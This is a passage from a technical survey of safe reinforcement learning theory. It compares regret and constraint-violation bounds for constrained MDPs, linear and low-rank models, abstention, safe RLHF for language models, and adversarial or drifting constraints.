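A small margin must therefore increase regret, but the lower bound does not show that 1/d′ has to multiply √T, as it does in the upper bound. The stated gap between the two bounds, a factor of H²√m, leaves out a further factor of 1/d′. With m = 5, H = 10 and d′ = 0.25, the upper bound falls below HT only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

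In another simulation, a robot had to avoid rocks and cliffs on a 10-by-10 map, where its movements could deviate from its commands. LSVI-NEW never broke the limit and earned a reward of 53.6 per episode. An unconstrained learner earned 59.6 but broke the limit in 81 per cent of episodes. SLUCB-QVI, an earlier safe algorithm designed for problems where only actions can be unsafe, earned 54.9 and broke the limit in 71 per cent.

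Star-convexity is a poor fit for obstacles, because a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but not halfway between. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues) proves a regret bound that also covers sets that are not star-convex.

### Exploring aggressively instead

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, drop the known safe set and accept some violations. In their algorithm, LSVI-AE, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

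optimistic future reward − Z · [optimistic cost − b′]₊.

The weight Z rises with every observed excess and is at least k in episode k. Unlike the dual variable λ in primal-dual learning, Z never falls after a safe step, so safe steps cannot cancel unsafe ones. Early on, Z is small and the learner tries actions that look dangerous. Wei and colleagues defend this as the quickest way to find out what is safe.

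A truly safe action carries no penalty, so the learner chooses a penalised action only if its reward estimate makes up for the penalty. Reward estimates never exceed H, so the optimistic excess in episode k is at most about H/k at each step. These excesses add up to order H² ln T over the whole run. The rest of the violation comes from estimation errors and is of order H√(mT) for linear costs. Regret is of order √(m³H⁴T). Lower bounds of order mH√(HT) on regret and √(HT) on violation show that the regret and violation bounds both have the best possible dependence on T.

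LSVI-AE assumes that every state has a safe action, though the learner does not know in advance which action that is. The algorithm can fail if some states are dead ends with no safe action, because it leaves the penalties out of the values it passes back to earlier steps. In the four-state example, the short cut therefore keeps its full reward of 1, and the learner would keep taking it. This would add a violation of about 500 over 10,000 episodes, compared with about 55 for SUCBVI. SUCBVI and SVAE need only a safe policy from the starting state, although Wei and colleagues call LSVI-AE's assumption necessary for a feasible problem.

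The table leaves out logarithms and terms that do not grow with T.

| Algorithm | Regret | Step-wise violation | Known in advance | Can handle dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUCBVI | H²√(SAT) | √(SHT) | Nothing about safety | Yes |
| SVAE | √(SAH · T · Var⋆) + S√(AH³ · min(T, 𝒞)) | H√(SAT) | Nothing about safety | Yes |
| LSVI-AE | √(m³H⁴T) | H√(mT) | Features | No |
| LSVI-NEW | H³√(m³T)/d′ | 0 | Features, possible next states, a safe set and its costs | Yes |

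### When there is no reset

All four algorithms start each episode from a reset. The surprise term for SUCBVI relies on this, because resets limit the damage from a fall into the pit to at most H steps. In a single run without resets, the first fall could spoil every remaining step, and no learner could make up for it.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) points out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that the learner can recover from any error. In bandits, bounded rewards ensure this. MDP theory usually assumes either a reset or a path from every state to every other, and the paper credits Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), among others, with noticing how much standard algorithms rely on this assumption. The average-reward bounds also rely on it, since the diameter D in the bound for PSConRL is infinite if the learner cannot leave the pit.

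One answer is to explore only states from which the learner can return. A 2016 method by Turchetta and colleagues adds a state to its safe region only if the learner can reach it safely and get back. According to Shi and colleagues, the method assumes that each action leads to one known next state, so the learner can check the way back before it moves.

A learner can stay safe without being able to return. For example, a step-wise limit lets a learner enter a room with no cost and no reward, even if the door locks behind it. The learner will never break the limit there, but it will also never earn any reward again. A rule that requires a way back excludes this room, but it also excludes a locked room that gives the highest reward forever, so a learner that must always be able to return may have to give up the best safe policy.

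Caution of this kind can also reduce reward when movements are uncertain. In the robot simulations, a 2018 algorithm designed for deterministic movements never broke the limit, but its reward was only 33.1 per episode, compared with 53.6 for LSVI-NEW.

### Abstaining when a mistake has no largest cost

Methods that mix exploration with a safe baseline need a bound on how far an exploratory action can exceed the limit. If the baseline is 0.25 below the limit, the learner can try an action that may exceed the limit by 1,000 only once in about 4,000 rounds. If there is no bound on the excess, the learner can never try the action.

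Liaw and Plaut study this last case without a baseline margin. In each round the learner sees an input (a list of numbers) and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. Abstaining gives no information about what committing would have earned. The model assumes that committing earns a positive reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

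Their first result shows why the learner needs caution. Suppose the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, and the reward for committing on an input is 1 minus L times that input's distance from the origin. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. The result applies to many standard bandit algorithms because they begin by trying every action once.

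The second result shows that even a cautious learner's regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where committing might give a reward of 1 or of 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment in the bad case causes a regret of 999, while never committing in the good case causes a regret of 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. The learner cannot tell the cases apart without committing, so if each is equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500.

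Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm that commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where the data have not shown that committing is harmful. Because rewards can change only at a limited rate, one commitment can lose at most 10 when L = 1 and the region's radius is 10. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the regret grows more slowly than T.

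The bound grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, as is usual for problems that assume only this kind of smoothness. With ten intervals per coordinate, the learner would have to examine 1,000 cells for three coordinates and 10 billion for ten. The method therefore suits inputs with only a few coordinates.

The trusted region also grows with the length of the run, so the largest loss the learner risks in one round grows too. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the average loss small, but it does not let the user cap the harm from a single mistake. Abstaining, like a do-nothing baseline, is not always safe in practice, although the model assumes it is.

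## Large state spaces and function approximation

The bounds for tabular algorithms, which store a separate estimate for every state, are useless when there are too many states to visit. If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no sensor readings, there are about a million states. With 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 52 million combinations of step, state and action, and the √T term for OptCMDP falls below HT only after about 550 trillion episodes. LSVI-NEW and LSVI-AE avoid this for step-wise limits by describing states and actions with a short list of features. The same approach works for limits on the expected total cost of an episode, but the learner can no longer plan with a linear program.

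### Two linear models

Write dim for the number of features. A linear MDP has a known list of dim numbers φ(s,a) for every state and action, and its transition probabilities are

p(s′ | h,s,a) = φ(s,a) · μ(h,s′),

where the learner does not know μ. Rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the features. The expected value of any function V of the next state is then φ(s,a) · w for some list of weights w, so the learner can estimate it by linear regression without learning the probabilities themselves.

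A linear mixture MDP, also called a linear kernel MDP, instead has

p(s′ | h,s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′) · θ(h),

with known features ψ and dim unknown weights θ(h). For example, an engineer may have three simulators of a vehicle and know that the real vehicle behaves like some weighted average of them, so that dim = 3.

Tabular problems are special cases of both linear MDPs, with dimension SA, and linear mixture MDPs, with dimension S²A. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* that, in general, neither model implies the other.

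### From visit counts to a norm

In a tabular problem, the confidence width is proportional to 1/√n after n visits. With features, the learner collects its past data for each step in the matrix

Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the state-action pairs it has visited at that step. The width at (s,a) is a multiplier β times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which measures the length of φ(s,a) relative to the data. If every pair has its own feature, Λ is diagonal with entries 1 + n, and the formula reduces to β/√(1 + n).

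If state-action pairs share features, data on one pair narrow the confidence width at others. In the earlier dose example, the dose is the only feature. After 10,000 doses of 0.1, the width at a full dose is β/√101, or about 0.1β, even though nobody has received a full dose.

The sum of the widths depends on dim because there are only dim independent directions to learn about. A large width means that φ points in a direction with little data, and visiting that pair adds data in exactly that direction. For features of length at most 1, a result called the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths at one step, without the multiplier, by 2·dim·ln(1 + T/dim). The widths themselves therefore add up to at most

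√(2·dim·T·ln(1 + T/dim)).

With 10 features and a million episodes, this is about 15,200, or 0.015 per episode, however many states there are.

### OPDOP

Ding and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind for an online primal-dual method in a CMDP with features. Their algorithm, OPDOP, applies to linear mixtures. It updates the policy and λ much as OptPrimalDual-CMDP does, with λ kept between 0 and 2H/ρ. Before each policy update, the learner also mixes in uniformly random play with weight 1/T, so that no action's probability gets too close to zero. The main change is in how the learner evaluates a policy. Regression on the features, with a bonus for the width, replaces the table of transition frequencies. Regret and signed violation are both of order dim·H³√T, up to logarithms. (The published bound, dim·H^2.5·√T, has the same meaning, because its T counts steps instead of episodes.)

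The published bounds have no ρ in them because the "absolute constants" in the theorem contain it. The regret proof has a term of about

(1 + 2H/ρ)² · H√(T ln A)/2,

which grows like 1/ρ². With H = 10 and A = 5, this term falls below HT after about 80,000 episodes if ρ = 1, but only after about 660 million if ρ = 0.1. The smaller policy step of OptPrimalDual-CMDP would reduce the dependence to 1/ρ.

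Treating a tabular problem as a mixture also gives a looser bound than necessary. With 20 states and 5 actions, dim is 2,000. Ding and colleagues therefore prove a separate tabular bound of order H³S√(AT), which is smaller by a factor of S√A, or about 45 in this example. In large problems, the regression feature takes the most computation. It is a sum of ψ(s,a,s′)·V(s′) over all next states, which the learner has to compute exactly or approximate by sampling.

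### Why the policy has to be a softmax

In a linear mixture MDP, the unknown weights θ do not depend on the value function V. OPDOP can therefore pair the data from each past episode with that episode's value function, which the learner had fixed before it saw the next state. In a linear MDP, the weights w depend on V, so the learner must rerun the regression on all past data with its newest value function. That function depends on the same data, and ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this dependence.

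The standard solution is uniform concentration, which means proving that the interval holds for every value function the learner could have produced. There are infinitely many such functions, so the proof uses a finite grid with a point close to each one. In unconstrained problems, this works because the value of a state is the largest Q-value among its actions, and a small change in Q changes the maximum only slightly.

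The covering argument fails in a CMDP because the learner needs separate values for reward and cost under a policy that maximises a combination of the two. In the two-action example, a greedy learner plays the risky action at λ = 1.999 and the safe one at λ = 2.001, so its cost jumps from 0.75 to 0.25. No finite grid can cover such jumps closely.

A 2022 analysis by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff uses a softmax policy instead, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(score/κ). If no score changes by more than ε, the probabilities change by at most 8ε/κ in total. With κ = 0.01, the cost in the example falls only from 0.506 to 0.494 between the same two values of λ. Randomising can lose up to κ ln A of reward per step, but κ can be very small because 1/κ enters the width only through a logarithm.

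The method is model-free, and its regret and signed violation are both of order √(dim³H⁴T)/ρ.

### Obstacles to strict safety

The tabular algorithms with zero violation solve a linear program whose size depends on S. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, explain why the Lagrangian cannot simply replace this program. Regression can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative future cost, so the learner clips them to the possible range at every step. After clipping, the estimated cost of a policy may no longer be linear in any occupancy measure, so the estimated cost of a mixture of policies need not be the average of their estimated costs, and strong duality can fail.

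Algorithms for safe linear bandits also rely on a known safe action, represented as a vector, to keep the pessimistic problem solvable from the first round. In a CMDP, the known safe object is a whole policy. It may be a complicated function of the state, and no single vector represents it.

Adjusting λ a little after each episode cannot give zero violation either, because an unsafe policy may run before λ has risen far enough. A 2024 algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff searches for a suitable λ within each episode and bounds the positive violation by order √T. Its computation can grow like T^H, which is 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 episodes of 10 steps. Some episodes may still be unsafe because the algorithm does not use pessimistic costs.

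### Zero violation in polynomial time

OPSE-LCMDP, the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, combines pessimistic costs with a faster search. It requires a linear MDP with known features, a finite number of actions, a fixed starting state, one constraint, and a baseline with known margin d. The analysis takes rewards and costs as known for simplicity. For each λ, the learner computes a softmax policy from the last step backwards, with scores equal to the optimistic reward plus an extra bonus, minus λ times the pessimistic cost. It then proceeds as follows:

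1. If the policy for the largest allowed λ has a pessimistic cost above b, play the baseline.
2. If the policy for λ = 0 has a pessimistic cost of at most b, play that policy.
3. Otherwise, repeatedly halve the interval between a λ that fails this test and one that passes, and finally play the policy for the λ that passes.

The learner plays only the baseline or a policy that passed the test, so every episode is safe with high probability. Suppose the learner in the two-action example knows everything except the risky action's cost, which it bounds above by 0.85. With κ = 0.01, ten halvings of the interval [0, 4] for λ lead it to play the risky action 37 per cent of the time. The highest probability it could justify from its data is 42 per cent.

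Halving the search interval for λ avoids an exponential number of rounds. A change in λ alters the softmax at the last step, which alters the scores at the step before, and so on, so the sensitivity of the estimated cost to λ can be as large as (HT)^H. A search in equal steps would need a number of grid points proportional to this sensitivity. Halving needs a number of rounds proportional to its logarithm, or about 170 rounds for 10,000 episodes of 10 steps.

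The learner needs the baseline only while it is unsure about the baseline's performance. The proof shows that the largest λ passes the test once the confidence widths along the baseline's path have a small sum. Each baseline episode adds data along that path, so the learner plays the baseline at most about dim³H⁴/d² times, up to logarithmic factors. With dim = 10, H = 10 and d = 1, that is 10 million episodes, ignoring those factors. Each episode can lose up to H in reward, so this part of the regret should be of order dim³H⁵/d². The published theorem has H⁴ instead of H⁵ and appears to omit the factor of H from the loss per episode.

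The term that grows with T is

H⁴√(dim⁵T)/d.

Its size comes from the extra bonus, which makes up for pessimism as reward inflation does in OPB. The bonus can reach about dim·H²/d at each step. The learner must also predict the bonuses it will collect later, and the uncertainty in that prediction adds another factor of dim·H.

With dim = 10, H = 10 and d = 1, the bound falls below HT only after 100 billion episodes. With 5 actions, it is smaller than the √T term in the DOPE+ bound only when there are more than about 4,500 states. Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm in several small linear CMDPs. Neither it nor DOPE violated the constraint, but the 2024 algorithm whose computation grows as T^H did.

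Their method does not extend easily to several constraints, because λ becomes a list and there is no single interval to halve. Starting states chosen by an adversary are also a problem, since the bound on baseline episodes assumes that every episode starts in the same state.

### Learning the features

A low-rank MDP has the same structure as a linear MDP, but the learner does not know φ. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a finite collection of candidate features, one of which must be exactly right. In each round, its algorithm, MFRLC, learns features, plans with optimistic regression and a softmax policy, and then updates λ.

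Good features must predict the next value of every relevant function V. The algorithm therefore plays a game in which one side proposes features and the other looks for a function that they predict badly. The algorithm subtracts from the prediction error the smallest error that any candidate achieves on a separate set of data. Otherwise, the second side would favor functions with a lot of random noise, which no features could predict.

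Regret and signed violation are both of order dim²H³A^1.5·T^(3/4)/ρ. The squared prediction error the algorithm allows in round k shrinks like 1/√k, so the error shrinks like k^(−1/4), which sums to order T^(3/4). It is an open question whether regret and violation must grow faster than √T when the features are unknown.

These sums leave out most of the learner's interaction with the environment. In every round, the learner also makes 2H exploratory runs, each of which follows the previous policy up to some step and then takes a random action. With H = 10, the theorem counts 10 steps per round and leaves out 110. The random actions continue in every round, so if they lower reward or violate constraints by an amount that doesn't shrink over time, including them would make regret or violation grow linearly in T.

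Even for the rounds the bound counts, its exponent gives little information about a run of realistic length. With dim = 10, H = 10, A = 5 and ρ = 1, the bound falls below HT only after about 10²⁰ rounds, and with dim, H and A all equal to 2, only after 4 million. A √T rate would not fix this by itself, because a learner that earns nothing for 10,000 episodes and plays optimally afterwards satisfies a √T bound with a large enough constant. If the run ends after 10,000 episodes, the learner's regret equals the entire reward it could have earned.

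The table leaves out logarithms and terms that do not grow with T.

| Algorithm | Model | Regret | Violation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPDOP | Mixture, known features | dim·H³√T, with a hidden factor of up to 1/ρ² | Signed, order √T | Sums over all next states |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | Linear, known features | √(dim³H⁴T)/ρ | Signed, same order | Unsafe episodes can cancel |
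| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | Linear, known features | √(dim³H⁴T) | Positive, order √T | Computation of order T^H |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Linear, known features | H⁴√(dim⁵T)/d | 0 | One constraint, safe baseline |
| MFRLC | Low-rank, learned features | dim²H³A^1.5·T^(3/4)/ρ | Signed, same order | Exploratory runs not counted |

### Barriers and human preferences

Another approach drops the linear model and changes the policy in steps small enough to stay safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to language models that learn from human judgments. They aim to make responses as helpful as possible, subject to harmlessness limits that every policy run during training must meet.

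Their method maximises reward plus a log barrier:

R(π) + η · Σ ln(slack of π under each constraint).

The logarithm falls without limit as any slack approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. In the two-action example, the expression x + η ln(0.25 − 0.5x) is largest at x = 0.5 − η. With η = 0.05, the learner plays the risky action 45 per cent of the time and gives up 0.05 in reward to keep a slack of 0.025.

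Evaluators tell the learner which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, and whether a single response is acceptable, but the learner never sees a numerical reward or cost. A known link function converts the true scores into the probability of each answer. With the common logistic link, if 60 per cent of evaluators accept a response, its score is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 on the safe side of the limit.

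To find out how to improve, the learner changes its policy parameters slightly in a random direction and compares the responses before and after. This can be unsafe in two ways:

- The changed policy may itself break a limit. The safety guarantee therefore covers these test policies as well as the main ones.
- The estimated direction of improvement may be wrong. Earlier methods use one random direction per update, which is right on average but can be far off in any single update. Chen and colleagues average over many directions and generate both responses from the same random seed, so that they differ only where the policies do. They also use low estimates of the slack and limit each step accordingly.

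The proof assumes a starting policy with known slack, known link functions, control over the random seed, and limits on how sharply the policy can change with its parameters. It also requires extended MFCQ, a condition on the constraints near the boundary.

Here dim is the number of policy parameters. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ + dim³/ε⁵ responses and 1/ε⁸ + dim⁵/ε⁷ human answers to come within ε of the best reward. Chen and colleagues' description of the leading terms as independent of dim holds only when ε is below 1/dim³ for responses and 1/dim⁵ for answers. With 10 parameters and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 100 million responses and a trillion answers.

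In experiments on a small CMDP and a language-model task, the method stayed strictly within the constraint limit throughout training. A primal-dual method repeatedly exceeded it but came closer to the best reward.

### What could hold for a neural network

The linear-MDP assumption is the hardest to defend because it requires the environment's transitions to be exactly linear in a fixed feature map φ. If φ is the last hidden layer of a network, it changes during training. The assumption can also fail in states the learner has not visited, even if the data from visited states are consistent with it.

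A wrong feature map can also break the safety guarantee without any warning. Suppose two states have the same features, but an action has a cost of 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If 90 per cent of the data come from the first state, the cost estimate converges to 0.3 and its confidence width shrinks to zero. A policy that takes this action in the second state then appears to satisfy a limit of 0.5, although the true cost there is 0.75. MFRLC assumes that one of its candidates is exactly right, so its guarantee still depends on the collection of candidates. In its experiments, MFRLC replaces the adversarial game with an ordinary neural training method, which the theorem does not cover.

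Neural networks already use softmax policies, but not with the temperature κ that the proof requires. For OPSE-LCMDP with dim = 10, H = 10, d = 1 and a million episodes, κ is about 10⁻⁸ before constants, while the scores can reach about a million. The computation then needs about 14 significant digits, but the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks provides about 7.

The barrier method needs no linear model of the environment, and two of its assumptions are realistic for language models. Developers can fix the random seed when they generate responses, and they can test a starting model to estimate its slack. The limit on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters is harder to satisfy. It holds for simple softmax policies, but in a deep network the effect of one layer's weights is multiplied by the other layers' weights, so no single limit covers all possible weights.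 A developer could enforce a limit by bounding the weights, but that limit may be so large that the safe steps are tiny.

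## Constraints that change over time

All the safety guarantees so far assume that costs have fixed averages, so old observations of an action remain evidence about its cost. If only the rewards change, as in the S-OPS setting of Zuo and Stradi, the learner can still use old observations to certify that policies are safe. If costs drift slowly, it can rely only on recent observations. If an adversary picks new costs for every episode, past costs may be useless for predicting the next episode's costs, and the definition of regret also has to change.

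### Why a learner cannot match the best policy on average

When costs change over time, a natural benchmark is the best fixed policy whose total cost over the run is at most bT. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that no learner can guarantee that its average regret against this benchmark and its average violation both go to zero.

A variant of the two-action example shows why. Suppose a run has 12,000 episodes, and the safe action always costs 0.25. The risky action costs 0.75 for the first 8,000 episodes. For the last 4,000, its cost either drops to zero or stays at 0.75.

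With the low-cost ending, the risky action has an average cost of 0.5, so always playing it respects the limit and earns 12,000. A learner with little regret must therefore play it in almost all of the first 8,000 episodes, and so exceeds the limit by about 0.25 · 8,000 = 2,000. If the unchanged ending follows, playing safe in every remaining episode reduces the excess by 0.25 · 4,000 = 1,000, leaving the learner about 1,000 over.

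To be sure of recovering, the learner must play the risky action at most 6,000 times in the first 8,000 episodes, but then its regret with the low-cost ending is at least 2,000. In general, the regret with the low-cost ending plus twice the signed violation with the unchanged ending is at least T/6, so one of the two must grow in proportion to T. Showing the learner the costs of both actions after every episode would not help, because the costs are the same in both cases for the first 8,000 episodes.

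Mannor and colleagues use a game with two actions and a limit of 0 on average cost. The first action always earns 1, and the opponent decides whether it costs 1 or −1. The second always costs −1 and never earns more than 0. The opponent sets the first action's cost to 1 until the learner's share of it falls to 3/4 of all rounds, then to −1 for equally many rounds, and repeats this cycle forever. If the share never falls that far, the learner's average cost settles at least 0.5 above the limit. If it does, then by the end of the cycle the first action has cost 1 in exactly half the rounds. Always playing it would have met the limit and earned 1 per round, but the learner has played it in at most 7/8 of the rounds and so has earned at most 7/8 per round.

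They also derive a guarantee for a learner with one constraint. In this game, if the opponent gives the action a high constraint cost in a fraction q of rounds, the learner can guarantee an average reward of 1 − q. At q = 1/2 that is 0.5, while the best policy in hindsight earns 1.

### A comparator that is safe in every episode

Most later work compares the learner only with policies that satisfy the limit in every episode. In the 12,000-episode example, such a policy plays the risky action at most half the time and earns 6,000 whichever way the example ends. The coin-toss policy earns the same without any violation.

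This benchmark can be weak, because one episode in which the risky action costs 1 would lower the permitted probability to 1/3 for the whole run, and the benchmark to 4,000. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes an intermediate benchmark that must meet the budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1 it meets the budget in every round, and with K = T it is the benchmark from the impossibility result.

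Random costs cause a further problem. If the observed costs in the example are independent and either 0 or 1, both actions cost 1 in about 19 per cent of episodes, so no policy is within the limit in every episode. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* that methods for adversarial constraints therefore do not directly carry over to the random case, where the comparator only has to be safe in expectation.

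The strongest results for the every-round comparator come from online convex optimisation. In each round the learner picks a point x from a convex set, then sees the whole loss function fₜ and the whole constraint function gₜ, where gₜ(x) ≤ 0 means that x is safe. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze) proves regret of order √T and positive violation of order √T·log T, without assuming a Slater margin. These rates depend on the weaker, every-round comparator as well as on full information, which removes the need to explore.

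The argument is short. Let Qₜ be the positive violation up to and including round t, and let Φ(Q) = e^(γQ) − 1. The learner runs gradient descent on the combined loss fₜ + Φ′(Qₜ)·[gₜ]₊, so the price of violation rises exponentially with the total so far. With suitable step sizes, its regret on the combined losses is at most c√T·(1 + Φ′(Q)) for some constant c, where Q is the final violation. The penalties it pays add up to at least Φ(Q), and a comparator that is safe in every round pays none. Hence

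Regret(T) + e^(γQ) − 1 ≤ c√T + c√T · γe^(γQ).

Setting γ = 1/(2c√T) gives Regret(T) ≤ c√T + 1 − ½e^(γQ). If losses lie between 0 and 1, regret is at least −T, so Q is at most 2c√T · ln(2(T + c√T + 1)). For c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2,000. The argument would fail for a comparator that was safe only on average, because it would incur penalties in its unsafe rounds.

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that, in two dimensions, a learner can achieve regret of order √T with violation of order T^(1/3). Researchers had widely believed that regret of order √T required violation of order √T in two or more dimensions. The learner takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. The set of such points can only shrink. When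 this second move has length p, the set either loses perimeter of at least p/2, or loses amounts of perimeter and area whose product is at least p³/4. Perimeter and area are finite, so the distances add up to at most order T^(1/3).

They conjecture that the violation of this method stays constant in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, the best known lower bound on violation does not grow with T, so whether violation must grow is an open question. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, instead accept more regret to reduce violation. Ignoring other factors, regret of order T^β allows violation of order T^(1−β) when β is at least 1/2. With β = 3/4 and a million rounds, regret is about 32,000 and violation is about 32.

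OMDPD, from *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, applies the exponential penalty to CMDPs. Its regret against the best policy that is safe in every episode and its positive violation are both of order √T, again without assuming slack. With adversarial costs, however, the learner sees the cost of every state-action pair after each episode, including pairs it did not visit. It can then learn the risky action's cost while playing safe, which removes the main difficulty of safe exploration. The paper also claims the result for adversarial rewards, although its problem definition assumes random ones.

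### A fixed fraction of the best reward

A learner can also aim for a fixed share α of the best reward in hindsight. Its α-regret is

α · T · OPT − Σₜ Rₜ(πₜ),

where Rₜ is the expected reward in episode t and OPT is the benchmark policy's average reward per episode.

The share comes from the S-OPS mixing rule, applied with the largest possible excess, H. If some policy σ has slack ρ in every episode, a mixture that plays any policy π with probability ρ/(ρ + H) and σ otherwise is always within the limit. If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least ρ/(ρ + H) of what π earns. A learner that does about as well as the best policy that is safe in every episode therefore earns at least about this fraction of the best reward. With H = 10 and ρ = 1, the fraction is only 9 per cent. In the 12,000-episode example it is 1/5, so the learner is guaranteed about 2,400, while the coin toss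 earns 6,000.

### Best of both worlds, with or without slack

A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has guarantees for both random and adversarial costs, and the user doesn't need to know which kind they face. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) gave the first such algorithm for episodic CMDPs, but it needs full information. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) removed that requirement. For adversarial costs, its learner earns the fraction ρ/(ρ + H) of the best reward that a policy feasible on average could have earned.

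Both algorithms are primal-dual, so their bounds depend on constraint slack even when costs are random. With a Slater margin ρ, regret and signed violation are of order √T/ρ². Without one, the dual variable has no fixed upper bound. The 2023 analysis lets it grow to T^(1/4), and multiplying this by estimation errors of order √T gives T^(3/4). This rate can be better even when slack exists. For example, with ρ = 0.25 and T = 10,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T/ρ² is 1,600.

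Yu and colleagues remove the need for slack in online convex optimisation with random constraints by changing the dual update. Slack normally pulls the dual variable back down. Their learner instead subtracts a small amount from the dual variable in every round, chosen so that the subtractions cancel the term in the regret analysis that would otherwise grow with the dual variable. Regret is of order √T and signed violation is of order √T·log T, whereas an earlier bound on violation had a factor of 1/ρ. The same method bounds positive violation under adversarial constraints when the comparator must satisfy the constraints in every round.

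*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, from 2025, abandons the dual variable. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, chooses policies from a set that looks safe under current cost estimates, and the set moves as the estimates change. After the Nth visit to a state and action, the learner updates the estimate by

new estimate = (1 − β) · old estimate + β · observed cost, with β = (1 + Γ)/N.

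When Γ = 0, this is the ordinary average. Γ stays at 0 until the observed signed violation exceeds a threshold of order √t, then rises with the excess. Suppose an action has cost 0.25 in each of 1,000 visits and its cost then jumps to 0.75. The ordinary average takes another 1,000 visits to reach 0.5, while the estimate with Γ = 99 takes about seven.

If costs are random, the violation stays below the threshold with high probability. The learner then estimates costs by ordinary averages minus a confidence radius, and every truly safe policy stays in its set, as in OptCMDP. Regret and positive violation are therefore of order √T with no Slater margin, even if rewards change arbitrarily. Converted to the notation used here, the bounds are H³S²√(AT) for regret and H²S√(AT) for violation. The violation bound has the same order as OptCMDP's, but the regret bound is larger by a factor of HS. In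 simulations with random costs, WC-OPS had regret comparable to OptCMDP's and significantly lower violation.

If costs are adversarial, signed violation is still of order √T, without any slack. The reward guarantee does need slack, and the condition is stricter. If the episode's limit is divided equally among its steps, some policy must stay at least ρ below each step's share in every state and action it uses, in every episode. A policy with one high-cost step and nine low-cost ones may have plenty of slack over the episode and still fail this test.

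The condition is stricter because each estimate is a weighted average of costs from different episodes, with weights that differ between states and actions. Combining these averages could remove slack in an episode's total cost, but not slack in every individual cost. Mixing a policy that has slack in every cost with any other policy, as above, gives √T α-regret with α = ρ/(1 + ρ), measured against the best policy that ignores the constraint. The earlier algorithms' guarantees were for a fraction of only the constrained optimum.

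The constants make the adversarial guarantee slow to take effect. In a million-episode run of the two-action example with δ = 0.05, Γ stays at 0 for at least the first 225,000 episodes, even if the learner exceeds the limit by 0.5 in every episode.

The table leaves out logarithms and all factors except T and the margins.

| Method | Costs | Learner sees | Comparator | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
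| Sinha and Vaze (2024) | Adversarial | Everything | Safe in every round | √T | Positive, √T |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, two dimensions | Adversarial | Everything | Safe in every round | √T | Positive, T^(1/3) |
| OMDPD | Adversarial | All costs | Safe in every episode | √T | Positive, √T |
| Policy optimisation (2024) | Adversarial | Visited costs | Fraction of constrained optimum | √T/ρ² | Signed, √T/ρ² |
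| WC-OPS | Random | Visited costs | Best safe policy | √T | Positive, √T |
| WC-OPS | Adversarial | Visited costs | Fraction of unconstrained optimum | √T | Signed, √T |

### Slowly drifting costs

When costs change gradually, the learner can aim to match the best permitted policy of each episode, and its shortfall is called dynamic regret. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) notes that dynamic regret against an adversary must generally grow in proportion to T. Bounds for drifting problems therefore depend on a variation budget B, which sums the changes in the environment between episodes.

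Suppose an action's cost moves by at most v per episode. If the learner plays the action in every episode and averages its last W observed costs, the average is off by up to about vW from drift and 1/√W from noise. The best choice of W leaves an error of about 1.9·v^(1/3). With v = 0.001, this is 0.19, which is most of the safe action's slack of 0.25. With v = B/T, errors of this size add up to order B^(1/3)T^(2/3) over T episodes.

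*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves that dynamic regret in unconstrained linear bandits must be at least of this order. Such lower bounds also apply to constrained problems, because these include unconstrained problems as a special case, as *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes for its own setting.

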